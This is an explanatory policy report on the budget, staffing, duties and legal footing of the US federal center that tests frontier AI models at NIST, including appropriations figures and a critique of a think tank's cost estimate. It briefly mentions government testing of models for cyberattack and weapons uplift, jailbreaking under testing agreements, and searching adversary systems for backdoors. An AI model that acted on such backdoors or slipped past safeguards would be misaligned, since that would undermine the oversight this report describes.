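# Staffing, budget and state capacity of US civilian frontier AI oversight

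## The federal center for testing frontier AI and its duties

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the US government's main civilian office for testing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It has received $10 million a year since fiscal 2024. It was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) from 2023 to 2025 and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 until autumn 2026.

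Much of the center's work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A typical evaluation tests whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains why this work takes a good deal of skilled labor. A model's score depends on its scaffolding, the software that supplies it with tools and manages its attempts, so testers have to try several set-ups to find the limit of what the model can do. They then have to read the output, sometimes hundreds of pages, to see whether the model solved a problem properly, used brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

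How much of this the government can do depends on its state capacity, which is its ability to carry out what it has decided to do, as distinct from its legal power to decide it. An agency can have a duty but lack the means to carry it out. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with much greater ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was already responsible for defending the country's critical infrastructure, but according to IFP, it still had no access to the model weeks after the release.

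### Why a measurement agency has this work

NIST maintains the national measurement standards and provides the calibration methods that laboratories and manufacturers use to check their instruments against them. It also works to keep those standards compatible with those of other countries. Congress gave the agency $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a budget hearing. Congress earmarked more than a third of that for specific one-off projects. The center's $10 million is about 0.5 percent of the total.

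There is a case for having NIST house the center that tests dangerous AI capabilities, even though NIST does not license, inspect or fine AI companies. Part of the difficulty with frontier AI is measurement, since there is no agreed unit for how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and two competent teams can test the same model and get different answers. NIST also already had the job of developing voluntary AI standards and risk-management frameworks with industry. And a developer probably takes less risk by showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot punish it for the results.

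Describing the center in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that companies want somewhere to have their models checked and added, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The drawback is that NIST has no power to compel a company that refuses to cooperate.

### From AISI to CAISSI

The Biden administration founded the center in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up without a law specifically establishing it, so a later Secretary could rename it and change its priorities by announcement.

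That happened within months of Donald Trump's return to office. In late May 2025, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (Axios, 2025) described a draft press release that gave the institute a new name and largely the same responsibilities. In June, Lutnick announced a different name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". In slides from that month, NIST (2025) presented the change as a reform made under Trump's direction and confirmed that the center would stay inside NIST. In substance, the center's emphasis shifted toward national security and foreign AI, and it took on a new role as industry's main point of contact in the government.

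The center's third name came from a wider change in vocabulary. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in official communications. Within a day, NIST retitled its 2017 general web page on AI *Super intelligence*. It also posted a notice that it was updating its wording, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). By October 12, Reuters was calling the center CAISSI in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

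Trump's order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already covers as artificial intelligence, so the new term has no new legal content. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that this covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people have set, which includes spam filters. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, calls the immediate change linguistic and notes that existing regulations and contracts can keep the old words. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. Giella found that agencies were still mixing the old and new terms in early December. NIST's page for CAISSI also still carries news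 items under the name CAISI.

### The duties, and how far they bind

The center's basic list of duties comes from Lutnick's announcement of June 2025. NIST still publishes it, with "AI" changed to "SI" and a few small edits, on the page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It has six items:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
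- make voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways of making a system misbehave;
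- coordinate with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and with the White House science office, on test methods and on the tests themselves;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work for US dominance of international standards.

These duties are a lot of work for one small unit, and they require different kinds of staff. Writing guidelines alone is slow. In November 2026 the center issued a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and NIST is taking public comments on it until February 22, 2027. The last duty is also in tension with the second, because the same office that tests American companies' models has to argue those companies' case to foreign governments.

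Lutnick's list is an instruction from a department head to one of his own units. It binds the center's staff for as long as the Secretary keeps it in place, but it places no obligation on any company.

A second set of tasks comes from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on July 23, 2025. The plan recommends more than 90 federal actions, and NIST (2026), in a briefing for its advisory committee, counted more than 25 that name the agency directly. Several are close to the center's existing work: advancing the science of AI measurement, keeping national-security evaluations up to date, and testing Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration also wanted NIST to go well beyond that work by helping to write security standards for AI data centers, publishing guidance that other agencies can use for their own evaluations, and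 bringing evaluators together at least twice a year.

The plan is only advice. The White House wrote "should" throughout rather than "shall", as IFP observes, so an agency that leaves a task undone breaks no rule. Not all of these tasks belong to the center, either. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, an older and larger part of the agency, has its own AI program, and in the March 2026 briefing NIST listed projects by both groups under the same recommendation on measurement science. Counting the center's tasks under the plan therefore requires some judgment about who inside NIST will do them.

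Trump used "shall" in his executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which binds the agencies it gives assignments to, within the limits of existing law and available money. He gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it. For those models, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.

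The order does not mention the center. The lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, about the design of these arrangements, but the Secretary is not in the smaller group of officials whom the NSA's director consults before designating a model. On August 3, two days after the deadline, a White House official said that the administration had finalized the tests, but did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

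The center therefore leads unclassified testing under Lutnick's list, while other agencies formally judge a model's hacking ability through a classified process. This could reduce the center's work or add to it, depending on how closely the NSA involves the center's staff. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House that June in favor of letting the center and the NSA work together, arguing that the center's experts had already earned the trust of the leading AI companies.

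That trust matters because companies submit their models voluntarily. The center works through written cooperation agreements called memorandums of understanding, and as of March 2026 NIST reported three with frontier AI companies. Such agreements give the center privileged access to models before and after release and let it share results with the developer in confidence. They also waive the terms of service that would forbid its testers to "jailbreak" a model, or get around its safeguards. No federal rule requires a developer to sign one. In the June order, Trump specified that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

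### Other civilian offices

Four other civilian offices have roles in frontier AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Kratsios, advises the President and coordinates policy. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of advanced chips and related technology. CISA protects civilian federal networks and takes part in the classified cyber testing. The Energy Department owns the national laboratories and is combining their supercomputers and data into a platform for AI-driven research under the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025).

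The center chairs a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members include the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA), the NSA, the military and the National Institutes of Health. The task force lets the small center draw on experts in nuclear physics and pathogens whom it could hardly afford to employ.

### What capacity consists of

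The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the year in which it ends. An authorization is a law that creates a program, or names a sum for it, without providing the money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend a stated sum in a fiscal year. For example, Congress authorized OSTP in a 1976 act that created the office and set out its duties, but the office's salaries depend on a yearly appropriations act, which provided $8.0 million for fiscal 2026.

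Agencies budget for staff in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person working full time for a year, so an engineer who works full time from April 1 to the end of September counts as half an FTE for that fiscal year. According to the House Science Committee, OSTP had 24 FTE in fiscal 2025 and an estimated 33 in fiscal 2026, on an unchanged appropriation. Staffing and funding are therefore poor guides to each other. The FTE count also covers only staff supported by OSTP's own appropriation, so it excludes people on loan who are paid by another agency.

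A staffing budget is of little use if the agency cannot recruit the people it needs. Federal agencies appoint staff under hiring authorities, which are legal bases for appointment, each with its own rules on competition, pay and length of service. These rules determine whether NIST can make an AI researcher a competitive offer before a company does. Outside help can fill some of the gap. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry-related risks produced through a partnership with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

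Capacity also depends on who sets the center's priorities and who decides what it may publish. The center had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Finally, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies on behalf of Congress, audits whether agencies have done what laws and executive orders require.

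## How the center is funded

Congress funds the center through Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the account that pays for NIST's laboratories. The center has no account of its own, and Congress sets its share in a document that accompanies the spending law. The center's budget therefore depends on how much Congress puts into the account, how much of that NIST must spend on AI, and how much of the AI money may go to the center.

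### From request to law

The budget process starts more than a year before the money is available. NIST drafts a request and sends it to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the department's and the administration's priorities. Commerce then submits it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for further review. The president combines the reviewed requests from all agencies into one budget request and sends it to Congress. This request is a proposal and does not allow any agency to spend money.

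In June 2026, NIST had its fiscal 2026 money, Congress was working on the fiscal 2027 budget, and NIST was already preparing its fiscal 2028 request for Commerce (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The center cannot spend money from the fiscal 2028 request until October 2027, about sixteen months later.

IFP points out that the administration prepared its 2027 request for the center before the release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which are both strong at hacking. The request therefore reflects an older view of how much testing the government needs.

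In Congress, the House and Senate Appropriations Committees each write a bill covering Commerce, the Justice Department and the science agencies. They can ignore the president's figures, as they did for fiscal 2026. The administration wanted to cut NIST by $325 million from its 2025 level of $1.157 billion, but a House subcommittee proposed raising it to $1.28 billion, according to MeriTalk. *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the Senate committee approved $1.6 billion. The final law gave NIST $1.8471 billion, more than either proposal, including $663.2 million for the one-off projects.

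Trump signed the law on January 23, 2026, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* by the budget tracker fedbudgetguy. Nearly four months of the fiscal year had passed by then.

### What "up to $10 million" means

The 2026 law gave NIST's research account a lump sum of $1,249.2 million. The center's money appears in the joint explanatory statement, where congressional negotiators explained how to divide that sum. According to the passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST must spend "no less than $55,000,000" on AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through the center.

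Congress instructed NIST to spend at least $55 million on all its AI work and no more than $10 million on the center. NIST could comply by giving the center $6 million and its other AI groups $49 million. It could not give the center $20 million on its own authority, even by taking the money from those other groups. Congress has therefore guaranteed the center no money, although NIST appears to treat the $10 million limit as the center's normal budget.

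Congress directed the agencies covered by the 2026 law to follow this explanatory statement, although such statements are not statutes. According to Federal Budget IQ, each agency had until March 9, 45 days after enactment, to send the appropriations committees a spend plan showing how it would divide its money. It also needs the committees' approval before it cuts a project listed in the statement or moves the project's money to another purpose (reprogramming). Gates and Szakal's calendar includes an executive-branch review of NIST's spend plan, so the administration has another chance to influence the center's allotment after Congress has acted.

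NIST may not spend everything it receives in the same year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a fiscal 2025 appropriation of $51 million for the whole AI program but only $38.2 million in obligations, which are commitments to pay, such as signed contracts or salaries that have come due. Some of the rest evidently carried over, because NIST expected to obligate $70.0 million in fiscal 2026 against a new appropriation of $56 million. The program also had 81 positions in 2025 but only 67 full-time equivalents of actual work. These figures cover all of NIST's AI groups and do not show how much of the shortfall was in the center. They suggest, though, that a bigger appropriation would not quickly lead to more testing if NIST could not fill its jobs.

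### The figures by year

The table gives the main sums for the center, for NIST's AI program (which includes the center) and for NIST as a whole.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Committee bills | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | — | — | Center: $10M |
| 2025 | — | — | Center: $10M<br>AI program: $51M<br>NIST: $1,157.0M |
| 2026 | NIST: about $832M | NIST: $1.28B (House subcommittee); $1.6B (Senate committee) | Center: up to $10M<br>AI program: $56M<br>NIST: $1,847.1M |
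| 2027 | Center: $27M<br>AI program: $73M<br>NIST: $853.9M | NIST: $1,299.8M (House committee) | None as of early December 2026 |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in each of its first three years. Congress funded Commerce for all of fiscal 2025 through a stopgap law instead of a regular spending bill. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at their previous funding level, which is consistent with the center getting the same amount again.

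Several other figures for the center are in circulation, and most of the differences come from what each one counts.

NIST describes the center's existing base as $11 million, which is $1 million above the ceiling in the 2026 explanatory statement. In federal budgeting, the "base" for a coming year is the current year's money plus adjustments for inflation and other routine costs. NIST added $0.947 million in such adjustments to its AI program for 2027. If it assigned all of that to the center, the base would be $10.947 million, which rounds to $11 million. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and it would give the center more than its proportional share of the adjustment, since the center has less than a fifth of the program's money.

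IFP puts the center's fiscal 2026 budget at $15 million. This includes the $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government-wide fund for improving agencies' technology. NIST could spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan was for developing tests and good practices so that federal agencies could adopt AI safely. That purpose is narrower than the center's present duties, but IFP counts the loan because the work overlaps. NIST's 2025 accounts also show a $4.3 million transfer for IT modernization from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund. This may be part of the loan, although NIST does not label it as such.

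The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so without another one, the center would lose about $5 million in fiscal 2027. The administration's request would therefore raise the center's resources by about $12 million from the $15 million that IFP counts for 2026, rather than by the $16 million that NIST describes.

Sources give the 2027 request for the center as either $27 million or $28 million. NIST's budget submission adds an expansion of $16.053 million to the $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal start with the same base but add $17.0 million, the increase for the whole AI program, and get $28.0 million. The House Science Committee divides that $17.0 million into the $16.053 million expansion and $0.947 million in routine adjustments. The $28 million figure therefore adds the adjustments to a base that may already include them. NIST's submission is the better source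 because it is more detailed, and the committee and IFP both use $27 million.

### What the administration asked for in 2027

NIST would spend $11 million of the $16 million expansion, separate from the center's $11 million base, on rapid tests of American and foreign systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security. The other $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of frontier models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". With the extra money, NIST aimed to publish eight rapid-testing reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027, rising to twelve a year by 2029. Without it, NIST expected to publish four in 2027 and five in 2029.

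The request includes 34 new positions, among them five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST counts these as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because it assumes about a quarter of the staff time will go unfilled while it hires. Pay and benefits come to $5.1 million, less than a third of the expansion. Most of the rest is for research contracts, other services, equipment, and communications and utilities.

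The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 53.8 percent, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. Two-thirds of the reduction comes from dropping the one-off projects rather than from cuts to NIST's own work. Without those projects, NIST's budget would fall from $1,183.9 million to $854 million, or about 28 percent. More than half of the remaining cut comes from ending federal support for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advises small manufacturers. The laboratories would lose $114.7 million, or about 14 percent.

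AI is the only research program that would grow under the request. It would gain 34 positions, while the manufacturing partnership would lose 89. Quantum science would lose 32 percent of its base funding, biotechnology 35 percent, and basic measurement research about $53 million. NIST planned to keep the same number of positions in these programs, so their staff would have less money for contracts, grants and equipment. Cybersecurity would lose less, $4.5 million.

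These cuts could also affect the center, which tests for biological and cyber threats, because specialists in those fields work elsewhere in NIST. If their programs shrink, the center may have to pay for more outside expertise or rely more on other agencies. The administration still clearly favored the center, proposing to more than double its base funding while cutting nearly everything else at NIST. The proposal would keep the rest of NIST's AI work at roughly its existing $45 million to $46 million.

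### The House and Senate bills

The House bill of May 2026 would give NIST $1,299.8 million, about $446 million more than the president requested, according to Gates and Szakal. The difference comes from restoring the manufacturing partnership and adding $274.6 million in local projects. But the laboratories, whose account pays for the center, would get $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the president requested. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut to this work at $119 million compared with fiscal 2026.

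House appropriators thus left NIST little room to expand the center without taking money from other research. The center's budget could still rise to $27 million, since that is only about 2 percent of the laboratory money, but other programs would face slightly deeper cuts than Trump proposed.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), on November 12, more than a month into the fiscal year. The committee labeled it a draft for use in preparing for markup, the session in which a committee debates and amends a bill. The draft provides about $81.1 billion for all the agencies it covers, compared with the $75.2 billion the president requested, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations* (James, 2026).

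The opening summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Irene Ngun's review for the Stand Up for Science Foundation, found that the Senate's bills would keep most civilian research accounts close to their 2026 levels. The bills also add or strengthen requirements for agencies to report how they spend their money. If funding for NIST's laboratories also stays close to its 2026 level, the center will have a larger account to draw on than under either the House bill or the president's request.

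The wording of the final explanatory statement matters more to the center than the total for NIST's research account. If negotiators again write "up to $10,000,000", NIST will be able to spend at most $10 million on the center, however large that account is. A higher ceiling would permit an increase without requiring one, while wording such as "no less than $27,000,000" would guarantee the center at least that amount.

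### The stopgap that expires on December 11

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, 2026, without a regular spending law for NIST. Congress instead passed a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps agencies running, usually at their existing funding levels. The resolution, which expires on December 11, followed a deal that Fischler (2026) reported in August in *Funding deal could spare agencies another shutdown fight*.

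A continuing resolution also normally excludes money for new programs (Rosenberg 2026, *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding*). While one is in force, the center is therefore funded at about the 2026 rate, and the 34 new positions remain a proposal. Congress can make exceptions, known as anomalies, and on November 23 the White House sent lawmakers a 12-page list of those it wanted. Rosenberg describes requests for missile defense, submarines, NASA's Moon program, wildfires, disease surveillance and air traffic control, but none for the center.

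Another stopgap is likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected one lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The administration has reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats prefer February. If the stopgap lasts until the end of March, half the fiscal year will have passed before the center can get its increase. Even if NIST then filled all 34 jobs on April 1, they would amount to only 17 FTE for the year, compared with the 25 in its plan.

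By December 3, a shutdown looked less likely. *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes optimism among senators of both parties. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had scheduled a procedural vote for the following week and said the text of a deal would need to appear before Monday, December 7. The main dispute, over restrictions on the war with Iran, did not involve NIST.

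If Congress misses the deadline, NIST will have to suspend any work it does not classify as essential. NIST avoided a suspension during the shutdown that began in January 2026 because Trump had already signed its full-year funding. A stopgap into February or March would leave the decision on the center's 2027 budget to the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers.

### Bills to authorize the center

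Separately from the spending bills, some lawmakers want to establish the center by statute. The bill that has advanced furthest, H.R. 9363 by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would do this, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

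Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". At the committee session, he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, arguing that the center would have too many duties for the smaller sum. He then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed and the number should be clearer when the bill was ready for a full House vote. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored an increase but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment, according to FedScoop.

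A month later, at a hearing with Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, Obernolte said again that the center would eventually need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources but did not commit to a figure. He linked the need to recruitment, since the experts the center needs can earn much more in the private sector. Obernolte's figure is in the same range as IFP's estimate of $84 million, although he presented it as a judgment about the center's growing workload.

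The Senate has an authorizing bill of its own, S. 3952, with a clause on hiring. Obernolte is also working with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call, the draft would give the center a legal basis, add safety provisions for frontier models, provide for monitoring of AI's effects on workers, and limit many state AI laws. The limits on state laws could make the draft harder to pass than a bill about the center alone.

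None of these bills would by itself give the center any money, because an authorization is not an appropriation. Congress could pass H.R. 9363 and still write "up to $10,000,000" in the next explanatory statement. Congress can also fund the center without passing a law to establish it, as it has done since fiscal 2024.

An authorization would still have some value, because a future Secretary of Commerce could not abolish a center that Congress had created by statute, and appropriators would have an agreed figure to aim for. That figure can also hold funding down, since House rules allow members to object to appropriations above an authorized level, although the House often waives those rules. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is already $7 million below the Trump administration's 2027 request, which is a reason to settle the figure before the bill passes.

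### Other ways to pay for the work

The center could get extra money without a larger appropriation from Congress. IFP lists several options that the administration could use on its own and one that would need a new law.

The largest option is to shift money within NIST's research account. IFP puts the account at about $1.1 billion and estimates that roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. It suggests looking first at the AI work of the Information Technology Laboratory, which overlaps with the center's. But the estimate looks too optimistic for fiscal 2026. Without one-off projects, the account held $843.9 million, so 70 percent of it would be about $590 million. That is still far more than the center needs, but most of it already pays for staff and laboratories. NIST would also need the appropriations committees' approval to exceed the $10 million ceiling. It could more easily give some of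 the center's work to its other AI groups, which would help with the workload without enlarging the center.

Another possible source is the Commerce Department's Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which IFP says typically supplies tens of millions of dollars a year across the department. The fund is for one-time investments, so it is suitable for buying computing equipment or building a set of tests, but a poor way to pay permanent staff. The center would also have to compete for the money with Commerce's other agencies.

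Other agencies could also pay the center for tests under the Economy Act, a law that lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, could use its own appropriation to have the center test a model it plans to use. The center would get money quickly, and the money would be tied to a definite need. But the paying agency would choose the work and could stop buying at any time. Agencies might not pay for general research on how to measure AI capabilities, even though every later test depends on it. IFP regards such payments, along with staff on loan from other agencies, as stopgaps that could not sustain even a limited version of the center.

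The remaining option is a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies, charities and others could support NIST's work. The EPIC Act, which lawmakers introduced in the previous Congress and have since reintroduced, would create it. IFP expects the foundation to be most useful for fellowships and partnerships with industry, where private money is easier to use than federal money, and says the center would still need appropriations for its core work.

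A foundation would also need strict rules about donors. AI companies have reason to support a center that helps them find dangerous flaws, but they also have an interest in how it reports on their models. If a developer paid for fellowships at the center while the center was testing that developer's latest model, outsiders would have reason to doubt a favorable result, even if the donation had no effect on it.

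## The staff and money its duties would require

NIST does not publish how many people work at the center. In its 2027 budget submission, it reports only a total for all its AI work, including the center's. That total was 93 positions in fiscal 2026, which NIST expected to yield 82 full-time equivalents.

The most specific public figure for the center's staff is 20 to 30 full-time employees. It comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, whose *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* cites a 2026 source listed only as "HKS", probably the Harvard Kennedy School. The range is plausible. The center gets about 18 percent of the AI program's appropriation, and 18 percent of the program's staff would be about 15 people, but the center could have more if NIST's other AI groups spend a larger share of their money on grants and outside contracts,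 or if part of the Technology Modernization Fund loan has gone to salaries.

Earlier reports are too patchy to show how the staff has grown or shrunk. By April 2024, five months after the U.S. AI Safety Institute was founded, the Commerce Department had named seven people to the institute's leadership team, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) described reports of a plan to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting those still on probation. Probation typically lasts a year, so the plan put at risk most of the people the institute had hired since early 2024.

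In November 2026, ABC News mentioned departures from the center, so the figure of 20 to 30 staff may now be too high. A month earlier, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, which would be 10 to 15 percent of a staff that size.

People who are not employees also do some of the center's work. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a page for outside experts, lists guest researcher arrangements alongside federal hiring. Other agencies can lend staff, known as detailees, and contractors can help write or run tests. NIST does not publish a count of the center's guest researchers, detailees, contractors or fellows. The number of people working on its evaluations could therefore exceed 30 at times, but outside helpers can leave when their own employers need them.

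Even 30 employees would give the center only about one person per task. The America First Policy Institute lists 15 tasks that the AI Action Plan gives the center, and Lutnick's list adds six, with some overlap.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP has made the most detailed public estimate of what these duties would cost. It sorted the tasks from Lutnick's list and the Action Plan into four groups and estimated the staff each group would need in an "equipped" center, which could carry out every task, and in a "limited" one. It estimated that the equipped center would cost $84 million a year and the limited one $26 million.

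IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the 2025 maximum in Washington under the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, facilities and administration, for a total cost of $351,360 per employee. The multiplier comes from NIST's fiscal 2025 accounts, in which internal operations cost 1.78 times as much as salaries.

At that rate, the center's $10 million pays for 28 employees if nothing goes to computing or contracts, 22 if a fifth goes to computing, and 14 if half does.

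The table shows the costs IFP gives for the four groups of tasks in a fully equipped center. The staff numbers come from dividing each cost by $351,360. All four results are very close to whole numbers, which suggests they match the numbers IFP used.

| Group of tasks | Yearly cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5M | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6M | 70 |
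| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7M | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2M | 29 |
| Total | $52.0M | 148 |

Nearly half of these people would build tests and write standards. IFP expects the tests to go many years without major updates, so the engineers who build them could later switch to running them. The 39 people in the monitoring group would test American and foreign models and study how other countries use AI. They would also help set up a clearinghouse where banks, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-enabled attacks and warn one another.

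To get from $52 million to the full budget, IFP adds one leadership, operations or other support employee for every six to ten technical employees. These 15 to 25 people bring staff costs to between $57 million and $61 million. IFP then adds 10 percent for other overhead. It also adds 10 percent of that new total for contracts and grants, and 8 percent for computing.

These steps give a total of $74 million to $79 million, $5 million to $10 million less than IFP's figure of $84 million. IFP's written method does not account for the difference. Having about 36 support staff would bring the total to $84 million, but that is one for every four technical employees, well outside the ratio IFP says it used. IFP describes the $84 million as an upper figure in its appendix but says in its summary that the center would need "at least" that much.

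With all the additions, each employee costs about $456,000 a year. An $84 million center would therefore have about 184 people, and a $26 million center about 57 if the same percentages apply to it.

The limited center would still test new models for the most serious risks, including cyberattacks, backdoors and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also hold the twice-yearly meetings of evaluators and keep a small team working on international standards. It would not run hackathons or do joint research with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it could do little to guide intelligence collection on foreign AI projects. Even this version would have about twice as many people as the center appears to have now.

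### The cost of computing

The 8 percent share that IFP assigns to computing is one of the least certain parts of its estimate, and IFP does not explain the choice in its written method. The table shows how the total changes if computing takes a larger share and everything else stays the same.

| Computing as a share of staff and overhead costs | Computing cost | Total for a full center |
|---|---|---|
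| 8% (IFP's assumption) | $5.7M | $84M |
| 20% | $14.2M | $93M |
| 50% | $35.6M | $114M |
| 100% | $71.2M | $149M |

There are good reasons to expect computing's share to be above 8 percent. Every set-up that testers try on a model uses computing time, and models that work on a task for hours use far more of it than models that answer a single question. The America First Policy Institute also says that expensive computing leaves the center with fewer staff for its budget than most agencies have.

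The cost of testing a model depends partly on who runs it. When a company gives the center access to an unreleased model, the company can run it on its own machines and cover some of the cost. The center has to supply its own computing power for open-weight models, which anyone can download, including many of the Chinese models it has a duty to test.

### A check against NIST's own request

NIST's fiscal 2027 request includes a $16.053 million expansion with 34 new positions. That is about $472,000 per position, close to the $456,000 in IFP's full calculation.

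But NIST and IFP divide the money very differently. Almost all the technical jobs in the request pay $143,913 or $169,279. The average salary for all 34 positions is about $145,500, a quarter less than the salary IFP uses. Pay and benefits together come to about $203,000 per full-time equivalent. The other $11 million includes $3.0 million for research and development contracts and $1.8 million for equipment. The request has no separate line for computing, which could fall under several headings.

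The cost per position would also rise after the first year, once NIST had filled all the new jobs. Paying all 34 people for a full year would add about $1.7 million, bringing the expansion's cost to about $522,000 per position unless NIST cut something else.

At $472,000 per person, the full $27 million request would support 57 people, as many as IFP's limited center. Adding the 34 new positions to a current staff of 20 to 30 gives a similar total of 54 to 64. Two calculations that assume different salaries therefore give reasonable support for the cost of a limited center. NIST has published nothing comparable for a center that could carry out all its duties, so the $84 million estimate depends much more on IFP's judgment.

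### Weaknesses in the estimate

IFP acknowledges that its single salary is too high for administrative staff and too low for senior researchers. Using NIST's average of $145,500 instead would reduce the $84 million to about $63 million. But NIST might struggle to fill the jobs at that salary, since federal pay limits already keep its pay far below that of AI companies.

IFP may also have counted some overhead twice. Its multiplier of 1.8 already covers facilities and administration, but IFP later adds 10 percent for "other overhead". Without that addition, the total would be about $76 million.

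The staff numbers matter more than either of these corrections. IFP based them on conversations with members of leading AI evaluation organizations and on staffing at similar bodies, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute. The people it consulted know how much work a good evaluation takes, but they may tend to favor more testing. The comparisons are also limited, because they show how many people other bodies employ rather than how many this center's duties require.

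IFP is also an advocate, and it published the estimate to argue for giving the center more money. It points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which shows that the government could afford the center but not how many testers the center needs. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain does. But the cost of testing a model does not rise with the size of a country's budget.

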